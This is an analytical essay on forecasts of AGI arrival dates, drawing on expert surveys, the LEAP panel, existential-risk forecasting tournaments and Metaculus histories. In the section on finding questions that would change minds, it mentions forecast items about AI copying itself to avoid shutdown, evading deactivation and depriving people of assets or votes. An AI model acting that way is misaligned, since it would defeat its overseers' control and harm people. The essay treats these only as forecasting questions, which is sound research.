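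The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts explained in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the column Armstrong and Sotala had read as "expert" recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than, say, a model. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and at least four others appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's background. Among people working on AGI, 54% of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead. Among other AI researchers, 27% were 10 to 25 years ahead and 23% were more than 75 years ahead. The clustering remained after this correction, but it was much weaker among mainstream researchers.

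The tendency to predict AI in about 20 years is weaker still in surveys. In a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s, which Müller and Bostrom reprint, the most common answer was more than 50 years. The median in their own survey was about 27 years away. The AI Impacts medians were 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, and only the last is inside the 15-to-25-year window. If researchers always put AI 20 years ahead, the predicted date should also move a year later every year. The AI Impacts median date hardly moved from 2016 to 2022, then jumped earlier in 2023.

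Armstrong and Sotala's sample may explain much of the difference, since people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it. In a quick comparison in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion series, survey dates were up to 23 years later than those in public statements by similar people. More worryingly, AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* reports that, apart from very old ones, earlier and later predictions are spread out in much the same way. This is weak evidence that forecasters weren't responding much to what they learned.

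### Asking the same people again

When the median changes between surveys of different people, individuals may have changed their minds or the second sample may contain more optimists. Zhang and colleagues could separate these explanations in 2019 because they surveyed a new sample and also recontacted the people who had answered in 2016.

The new sample's median was 2060, against 2058 for the 2016 respondents when pooled in the same way. Despite the similar medians, researchers may have come to expect later dates between 2016 and 2019. The 49 people whose answers could be matched had moved from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people the change wasn't statistically significant. The new sample also gave a slightly later date than the 2016 respondents despite having an easier milestone, machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker.

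Panels also lose people over time. Only 84 of the 352 original respondents replied to Zhang and colleagues. Of those who did, 14% had been undergraduates in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't. The Asian group had given much earlier dates, so losing more of them makes the panel's median later. Comparing each person's two answers prevents this from creating a false change over time, but it doesn't show how the missing people's answers would have changed.

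### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, launched a much larger panel, known as LEAP, in June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also surveys members of the public and 60 superforecasters, generalists selected for accuracy in earlier forecasting contests. The panel answers new questions every month, and the institute plans to repeat many of them over three years.

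Most LEAP questions are about quantities that can be checked later, such as the share of US working hours in which people use generative AI. Panelists give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, so the researchers can measure each person's uncertainty separately from the disagreement between people. Across all such questions in the first three rounds, individual uncertainty made up 49% of the total variation and disagreement the other 51%. In one case of wide disagreement, a quarter of the experts expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

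This split limits how much consensus among experts could narrow the pooled forecast. If every expert adopted the group's average view but stayed as unsure as before, the forecast's variance would fall by 51% and its standard deviation by only 30%. Murphy and colleagues found only small, rarely statistically significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, so mixing professions does not explain most of the disagreement.

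One LEAP question drew criticism when its results came out. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then estimated what percentage of panelists would choose each one as the best match at that time. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and could write a song as good as a major record label's. Critics said this left no proper option for anyone who expected little progress, and could make rapid progress seem more normal than it was. One LEAP author replied that "best match" covered slower outcomes too, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. This is a further difficulty with the question, because people who disagree about what AI can do today will give different answers even if they expect the same amount of progress.

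The institute's correction concerned a different objection. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, but the panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure of it, so the answers don't show how likely anyone thought each scenario was. In November 2025, the institute reworded its summary to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, but it left the three scenarios unchanged.

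### The spring 2026 results

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP when AGI would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Respondents forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

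Multiplying by 80% to account for the condition gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which moves the even-odds date from 2050 to the late 2050s. The 26-year range describes a typical expert's uncertainty and leaves out disagreement between experts. If the 49–51 split applied to this question too, the range for the whole panel would be about 1.4 times as wide, or 37 years. Comparing 2050 with the AI Impacts survey's 2047 doesn't show whether opinion has moved, because the LEAP target excludes physical work and many of LEAP's experts are not AI researchers.

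The institute has also asked the panel twice, nine months apart, how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. This is the clearest sign of convergence in any of these surveys, but it concerns the size of AI's impact rather than when transformative AI will arrive.

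Individual forecasts changed much more than the averages did. Over the nine months, 15% of the matched participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. The average squared change was therefore at least 0.26, while the square of the average shift was 0.15 for superforecasters and 0.04 for experts. Surveying different people each time would have shown the small average shifts but not the individual changes in opposite directions. If the panelists were updating rationally, the variance of their own forecasts should have fallen, on average, by as much as the average squared change. Comparing the two would show whether they had learned something or had just answered inconsistently.

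The panel also forecast METR's time horizon for software tasks. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. On a log scale, that was almost 90% of the growth the median expert expected by the end of the year, less than three weeks after the survey opened.

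Most panelists had probably answered by then, so their AGI dates may not take this result into account. The institute hasn't yet reported a second set of AGI dates from the same people. Once it does, it can check whether the panelists who most underestimated the time horizon moved their dates the furthest, and whether their ranges narrowed or only moved earlier.

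## Tournaments and structured debate

Most survey respondents answer alone and quickly, and gain nothing from being right. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether forecasters would come closer to agreement if they had months to argue and a reward for accuracy. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

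Participants worked in teams over four stages to refine their own forecasts and their written reasons for them. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good explanations, because it wanted people to make arguments that would improve other people's forecasts too.

Forecasts about 2060 can't be checked for decades, so for the long-run questions the institute asked forecasters to predict what other forecasters would say. If those others are also trying to be accurate, the best guess at their answer should be close to the best guess at the truth. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested this method on questions with checkable answers. Forecasters randomly assigned to it were as accurate as those scored on the real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method works over forty years. The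 method also gives people a reason to move towards the answer they expect from everyone else, which is awkward in a study of disagreement.

### What four months of debate did to the dates

One question was about the date of "advanced AI", defined as a single system that could reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The forecasts below come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). The last column divides the width of the range by the time from 2022 to the median.

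| Group | People answering | Median | 90% range | Width relative to the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 | 2035 to 2120 (85 years) | 224% |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2046 | 2029 to 2097 (68 years) | 283% |
| AI experts only | 9 | 2046 | 2029 to 2100 (71 years) | 296% |

Each date is the median of the individual answers, so the ranges show how unsure a typical member of each group was. The experts' range spans fewer years only because they expected advanced AI sooner. Relative to how long they expected to wait, they were less certain than the superforecasters. The 14-year gap between the medians is small compared with the uncertainty that people in both groups reported.

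During the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts rose by 35%. These figures measure disagreement within each group, not whether anyone's own range became narrower. If disagreement initially made up half of the superforecasters' total variance, roughly the share later found in LEAP, and their individual ranges stayed the same, the fall would have made their pooled forecast only about 17% narrower.

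The rise among the AI experts may mean very little, since there were only nine of them. If their dates had been evenly spaced from 2030 to 2062, one person moving from 2062 to 2079 would have raised the standard deviation by 35%. On a second question, about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the standard deviation fell by 42% among superforecasters and rose by 207% among AI experts, only five of whom answered it.

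The superforecasters' convergence involved more people, but it has at least two possible explanations. They may have learned from each other's arguments, or they may have learned what the others were going to say and been rewarded for giving similar answers. When the tournament closed, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected an easier version of advanced AI in 2028 and a harder one in 2040. The superforecasters had converged on a date 20 years later than the Metaculus date for the harder version.

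Much of the debate concerned evidence that everyone already had. Some participants argued for earlier dates because recent progress had been impressive and scaling laws might continue to hold. Others replied that a few good years were a poor guide to the long run, and that the scaling laws might fail, in which case AI would need new breakthroughs. More discussion of the same evidence couldn't settle who was right.

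Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts and superforecasters did little to change each other's views on long-run threats. They say this would be puzzling if participants were carefully updating on evidence, but less so if people seek to confirm what they already think when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. This group also overestimated how worried everyone else was. The evidence is suggestive, but someone who sincerely expects slow progress followed by a sudden transformation would make the same pattern of forecasts.

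After the tournament, the institute surveyed participants, this time without teamwork or rewards. It asked how likely AGI was by 2070, defining AGI as AI that can cheaply replace human labour entirely or that transforms the world to a comparable degree. The median superforecaster said 13%, and the median expert 25%. For transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, the median was 3.8% among superforecasters and 16% among experts.

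Some of these answers are inconsistent. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, which is only two years later. Their median probability of 15% growth was 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, although a later deadline can't make the event less likely. The second discrepancy is small, but after four months of practice, participants' forecasts still changed with the wording of the question.

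### The 2025 scoring

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the questions were about AI benchmarks. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result.

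| Benchmark | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The likelihood ratios in the last column show how strongly each result favours the experts' view of near-term AI over the superforecasters'. The four results aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to be wrong on all four. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to 1, therefore overstates the evidence. If the results amount to a single surprise, the evidence is closer to 3 to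 1.

Even that may overstate what the experts knew. The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, and there it made them less accurate. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The climate experts and AI experts were different people, but both groups had expected more from their own technology than the superforecasters did. An observer who knew only that experts tend to be optimistic about their subject could have predicted both results.

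Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but didn't clearly beat the trend algorithm. The algorithms had an advantage, since many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

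The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute had hoped that near-term results would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. If the most accurate forecasters had shared a view of the distant future, other people would have had a reason to adopt it, but they didn't share one.

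This leaves open whether accuracy on AI questions goes with a particular timeline. The institute compared accuracy with views of risk by 2100 rather than with arrival dates, and its accuracy scores mixed AI with subjects such as nuclear weapons and hydrogen prices. A narrower comparison might find a link, but there is reason to expect little from it. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants agreed much more about near-term AI than about its risks. When two people give a near-term result the same probability, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 whatever happens, so the result can't show whose view of later decades is better.

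The next group of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by then, and the AI experts gave 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio is 9 to 1 in favour of the experts. If he doesn't, which both groups thought far more likely, the ratio is 0.91/0.99, or about 0.92, which would barely change the relative credibility of the two groups.

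### Looking for questions that would change minds

Before the tournament's questions had resolved, the institute ran two studies to find better ones. Both were about the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, so their results bear only indirectly on when transformative AI will arrive.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the first, which took place in April and May 2023, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 22 people. Eleven were "skeptics", who thought AI very unlikely to cause human extinction this century, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other 11 were "concerned" experts. For eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

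This is called an adversarial collaboration, because opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 ideas for near-term questions. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each to answer and four that took about an hour each. Nearly all would have an answer by 2030.

The debate itself changed the forecasts little. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their forecasts credited the response of governments and the public to AI that spring. Each group could state the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have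 been the main obstacle to agreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues scored the questions in two ways. The first, value of information, measures how much one person should expect to learn from an answer. They calculated it on a logarithmic scale, which makes it equal to mutual information, the expected fall in the entropy of her forecast.

In one example, a forecaster called Alice sees a 20% chance of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and this would raise her forecast to 28%. If it doesn't happen, her forecast must fall to 15.7%, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%.

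| Answer | Alice's probability of this answer | Her forecast of catastrophe | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | | 20% | 0.722 bits |
| Yes | 35% | 28% | 0.855 bits |
| No | 65% | 15.7% | 0.627 bits |

The average entropy after she learns the answer is 0.35 × 0.855 + 0.65 × 0.627, or 0.707 bits. The answer therefore reduces her uncertainty by 0.015 bits on average, about 2% of the reduction she would get from learning whether the catastrophe happens. The question sounds important, and a score of 2% would have ranked it among the best for the concerned group. A "yes" would leave her more uncertain than she is now.

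The second score, value of discrimination, measures how much two people should expect a question's answer to reduce their disagreement. The question that scored highest was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the forecasts of two participants, a skeptic and a concerned participant, whom they call Blake and Yael.

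| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Probability of "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast if "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast if "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake and Yael give different probabilities to a "yes", so the researchers took the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than today. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, the question closes 5.35% of the disagreement. They had tried dozens of questions, and about 5% was the best they could do for a typical pair.

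The gap between Yael and Blake shrinks only if the answer is "no", in which case Yael becomes less worried and moves toward Blake's view. A "yes" would widen the gap, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all.

The expected gap also depends on whose probability of a "yes" is used in the average. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is 22.7 points, exactly what it is now. This follows from the martingale property, since she expects Blake's forecast to stay near zero. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points, so Blake expects Yael to move almost two points closer. All the predicted convergence comes from their disagreement about how likely a "yes" is.

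### How far to trust the scores

Some commonly discussed questions had no value for the typical member of either group, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030, and whether AI would write successful phone apps and publishable review articles by itself. Among the questions with answers due by 2030, the most valuable one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds (superforecasters for the skeptics, AI safety researchers for the concerned group). Such a change would be informative only because those people would presumably have seen other evidence first, so these questions don't show which evidence to look for.

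If the safety researchers became less worried, the concerned group would too, but most skeptics wouldn't change their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that this question would widen the disagreement between a typical pair by about 10%. The disagreement widens because, in the more likely case, the researchers don't become less worried and the concerned participant's forecast rises.

The scores depend on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened, and some evidence suggests they don't. One question was about two separate incidents in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people by 2030. The median concerned participant started with a 25% chance of existential catastrophe. Given these incidents, the median rose to 37% in the ten-minute version but fell to 17% in the hour-long version, perhaps because society would respond to the warning. With only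 11 people in each group and dozens of questions, luck probably also explains part of the top-scoring question's result.

The second study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), tried to find better questions through long interviews with experts. The researchers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters to name events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. An expert might name one event and then say what to watch for next if it happened, which produces a branching tree. The researchers wrote 75 questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and how it would change their estimate of extinction risk.

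McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every platform question. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). Among questions with later dates, they were 11 times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

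The highest-scoring question due by 2030, at 3.55% of the maximum, was whether AI systems would deprive large numbers of people of things like their assets, votes or freedom of movement. The best platform question scored 0.28%. A well-known bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test scored 0.27%, and a question about AI reaching parity with human intelligence scored 0.14%. The ninefold improvement started from a very small number, so it doesn't mean that any of the new questions would settle the debate.

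The comparison has other weaknesses. All the scores come from eight raters, who were relatively skeptical about AI risk and often answered very quickly. Popular platform questions are also a weak baseline, because people choose them out of interest rather than for what they indicate about human extinction. The experts' estimates are even less reliable, because only four to six experts forecast each question, according to one of the researchers in a discussion of the study.

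### From catastrophe to arrival dates

The ranking of questions for forecasts of catastrophe probably doesn't apply to forecasts of timelines. Many advances in AI have unclear implications for risk, because they show that the technology is more powerful but may also show that people can control it. When participants considered a year of 15% world economic growth by 2070, ten said it would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. For a forecast of transformative AI, that much growth would almost be the event being forecast. Questions about coding and mathematics, which scored poorly in the adversarial collaboration, might also score much better for forecasts of a date.

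The 5% figure may also be too low for timelines. The years before 2030 are a small part of the period up to 2100, but a large part of the wait for someone who expects transformative AI in the 2030s. The skeptics' forecasts of catastrophe were also so close to zero that they couldn't expect them to change much. Someone who gives an event a 0.1% chance can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that she will later raise it to 1%. Most forecasts of arrival by a date such as 2040 are much further from zero, so they can change more.

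The adversarial collaboration included two questions about timing, and the groups agreed closely on only one. Both thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the concerned group's median year for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics expected that people would remain necessary for a long tail of important tasks, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide against using the most powerful systems. Evidence that AI is getting better at cognitive work would do little to narrow this gap, because the skeptics already expect that improvement.

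The calculation for Blake and Yael applies to any pair of probabilities, including probabilities of arrival by a fixed year. Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AI by 2040 a 60% chance and another gives it 20%. Both think AI has a 50% chance of passing some test by 2028. A pass would move them to 80% and 35%, and a failure to 40% and 5%. The gap would be 45 points after a pass and 35 after a failure, which averages 40, the same as now. Whatever the numbers, if the two agree on how likely a pass is, the expected gap in percentage points can't be smaller than the present one.

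A single test could end their disagreement if they agreed on what each result would imply. Suppose both would move to 80% after a pass and to about 13% after a failure. To be consistent with their present forecasts, the first must think a pass is 70% likely and the second only 10%. Their disagreement would then have to be almost entirely about the next two years, with very little about what would follow.

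The Forecasting Research Institute makes a similar point in reply to the disappointing 5%. It argues that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would be expected to bring them much closer, because if one existed, "they would already disagree less." This explains well why such questions are rare, but it doesn't prove that they can't exist. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves describe an imaginary pair, with forecasts of 1% and 40%, whose disagreement one question would almost eliminate. The two agree on what a burst of economic growth by 2030 would imply, but one gives such a burst a 1% chance and the other 44%.

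The real participants met only half of that requirement. They disagreed about some near-term events, and the median probability of a "yes" on the METR question was 1% among skeptics and 25% in the concerned group. But even after a "yes", the median skeptic would have put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, compared with 25% for the median concerned participant.

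## Forecasts revised in public

A survey records what people thought on the day they answered. Metaculus keeps a continuous record, because its users can enter or revise a forecast at any time and see the combined result. Two of its questions about AGI have been open since 2020.

### What Metaculus users are forecasting

Anthony (2020) posed the easier question in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a single system must do several things that a typical college graduate finds easy, including solving the mathematics section of the SAT from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*. It must also be able to explain how it works.

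The harder question is about a "general AI system", and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces its criteria. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges, who can send text, images and audio, try to expose it as an AI. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions, average at least 90% on the MMLU exam questions, and do well on the APPS programming problems.

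Neither definition mentions jobs or economic growth. A system could meet all four criteria and still be unable to work independently enough to replace anyone, or it could transform office work but fail to build the car. The dates are for a public announcement, so a qualifying system could exist earlier, as Leong (2023) points out in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*.

### The large moves of 2020 to 2023

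In August 2020, the median for weakly general AI was 2032. By October 2021 it had drifted to 2047, and commenters on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) could only guess why. One wondered whether forecasters were reacting to the lack of a GPT-4 announcement. (The commenters write simply of "AGI", but their figures match the weakly general question.)

The median fell from about 2042 to 2036 by 12 April 2022, and to 2033 by 18 April. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) links the fall to news of the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a paper and model suggesting that developers had been training AI inefficiently. This was the question's sharpest correction up to then, but it only returned the median to about where it had been in 2020.

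OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 seems to have had little effect on the median forecast for this question. The median was already 2028 when the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament closed that October, and it was 30 October 2027 on 9 December, according to New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022).

The median forecast for the harder question was about 2070 in 2020, according to Sarma and colleagues, and mid-2057 in early 2022, according to The Decoder. By 20 April 2022, after the same three pieces of news, it had dropped to 2045. It dropped again to 2036 in July, rose to 2043 in September, and fell to 2040 in October. By late March 2023, ten days after the release of GPT-4, it was about ten years away. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may well explain that last drop.

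Some readers of Leong's post extrapolated the trend in the forecasts. A straight line through the harder question's medians fell by 5.5 years per calendar year and would have met the present in October 2025. A line through only the data from 2022 onwards fell by 16 years per year and would have done so on 31 October 2023. Both dates passed without AGI. Rational forecasters who expected the trend to continue would already have moved their forecasts earlier.

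### Did the range narrow?

Quartiles are harder to find than medians. The April 2022 figures below come from a reply to Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022), and the rest come from Metaculus pages, some dated only approximately. The last column shows the interquartile range divided by the time remaining until the median.

| Question and date | 25% | 50% | 75% | Range | Relative to time remaining |
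|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, April 2022 | 2032 | 2045 | 2067 | 35 years | 150% |
| General, early 2025 | Oct 2026 | Apr 2030 | Apr 2038 | 11.5 years | 220% |
| General, October 2025 | Oct 2028 | Jun 2033 | Jun 2045 | 16.7 years | 220% |
| General, mid-2026 | Mar 2028 | Nov 2030 | Oct 2036 | 8.5 years | 200% |
| Weakly general, April 2022 | 2026 | 2032 | 2044 | 18 years | 180% |
| Weakly general, start of 2025 | Sep 2025 | Dec 2026 | Oct 2029 | 4.1 years | 210% |
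| Weakly general, July 2025 | Dec 2025 | May 2027 | May 2030 | 4.4 years | 240% |
| Weakly general, August 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2027 | Jun 2030 | 4.4 years | 260% |
| Weakly general, mid-2026 | Sep 2026 | Sep 2027 | Nov 2029 | 3.1 years | 260% |

The forecast range for general AI, measured in years, shrank by three-quarters between April 2022 and mid-2026, but it grew from 150% to 200% of the time remaining. The range for weakly general AI also shrank in years and grew relative to the time remaining.

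A forecast that gives an event the same chance of happening every year has a relative range of 158%. The April 2022 forecast for general AI was therefore close to a constant chance of about 3% a year. Later forecasts have a wider relative range because they combine a sizeable chance of AGI within two or three years with a long tail. The crowd came to expect AGI sooner but did not become more specific about when it would arrive.

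The 2025 forecasts also show that the range in years can easily widen again. Between early 2025 and October, the median for general AI moved three years later and the range grew by five years. The median was still April 2033 in late February 2026, according to a copy of the page kept by Longterm Wiki. It then moved earlier, to September 2032 by mid-March and November 2030 by the middle of the year. METR reported its three-hour time horizon for the Mythos preview between mid-March and the middle of the year, but nothing in the record shows that this caused the change.

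### The movement test

Comparing a forecast's movement with the fall in its uncertainty requires a probability of arrival by a fixed year, which the quartiles give approximately. The end of 2025 is a good choice for weakly general AI because the outcome is now known. Metaculus still had the question open in mid-2026, so weakly general AI had not arrived by the end of 2025.

| Date | Probability by the end of 2025 | Movement |
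|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 25% | |
| 2023 | 50% | 0.063 |
| Start of 2025 | 31% | 0.036 |
| July 2025 | 25% | 0.004 |
| After 2025 | 0% | 0.063 |

The 2023 figure comes from The Decoder, which reported a median of January 2026. Total movement was about 0.165, and the fall in uncertainty was 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. The two are close, so this record shows no sign of excess movement. Daily figures would add some movement, but probably not much. Even if the probability fell from 25% to 10% during the drift of 2021 and returned to 25% in the spring of 2022, that would add only 0.045. The median's 15-year move during that drift looks far more dramatic than the change in probability.

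On the harder question, the crowd's probability of general AI by the end of 2032 rose from about 25% in April 2022 to 60% in early 2025, fell to 48% that October, and returned to about 60% by mid-2026. Movement was about 0.15, but uncertainty rose from 0.19 to 0.24, so the crowd changed its forecast a good deal and ended less sure of the answer. A rational forecaster can easily do the same. Movement would have to reach 3.75, 20 times the initial uncertainty, to be suspicious at the 5% level, so the test could detect only very large swings.

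The test also assumes a single forecaster, but the crowd on Metaculus changes. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1,499 forecasters when its median was April 2030, and about 1,900 by mid-2026. The reply to Gaensbauer warned of an inflow of new forecasters in April 2022, when the medians were falling.

New forecasters can create movement even if nobody revises a forecast. Suppose 100 people each give a 20% probability. If 120 newcomers each give 60%, the median jumps to 60%, which counts as movement of 0.16. Exciting news probably attracts people who already expected AGI soon, so a change in the median would tend to exaggerate how much the news changed people's minds. The median can also hide revisions, since it may stay where it is if half the crowd raise their forecasts and the other half lower theirs. People who enter a forecast and never return make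 the median slower to change.

In July 2020, Metaculus users started forecasting their own future opinion on AI timelines. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect* (2020) closed on 26 April 2022 with a median of May 2035 and a middle half running from May 2031 to October 2040. The answer was June 2030. A well-calibrated forecast misses its middle half 50% of the time, so one miss is weak evidence of poor calibration. But the forecast for weakly general AI, which was probably the one users were trying to predict, was already at 2032 when the question closed. Either the 81 participants expected that date to move later again, or many of them hadn't looked at their forecasts for a while.

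### Forecasters who changed their minds

Following named individuals avoids the problem of a changing crowd. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts forecasts from 13 people, Metaculus, and FutureSearch itself, a company that builds AI forecasting tools. Each had published at least two dated forecasts with some statement of uncertainty. The common target is AI that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people.

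Between 2023 and early 2025, most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier, with Tamay Besiroglu among the exceptions. During 2025, most of those who revised their dates moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their dates moved them earlier.

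The chart is better evidence of which way forecasts moved than of how far they moved or how certain the forecasters were. FutureSearch rounded the forecasts to four dates and admits that treating some of the definitions as the same is a stretch. The published ranges also used different percentiles, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone's range narrowed. People who haven't changed their minds also have less reason to publish a second forecast.

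Two reversals aren't in themselves a sign of irrationality. If forecasts were equally likely to move earlier or later in each of the three periods, two reversals would occur a quarter of the time. So many people moving together adds little evidence of irrationality, because they follow the same news and read each other's forecasts.

The reasons people gave at the time are more useful. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in August that he had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but there were no very large jumps. Someone who had assigned a meaningful probability to such a jump should then expect AGI later than before, even though AI progress had sped up. This is ordinary learning, and the same forecaster should move the date earlier again if a jump comes a few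 months later.

Events since then suggest that the 2025 revisions went the wrong way. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Todd's own projection of existing trends to the end of 2026 was also too slow. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

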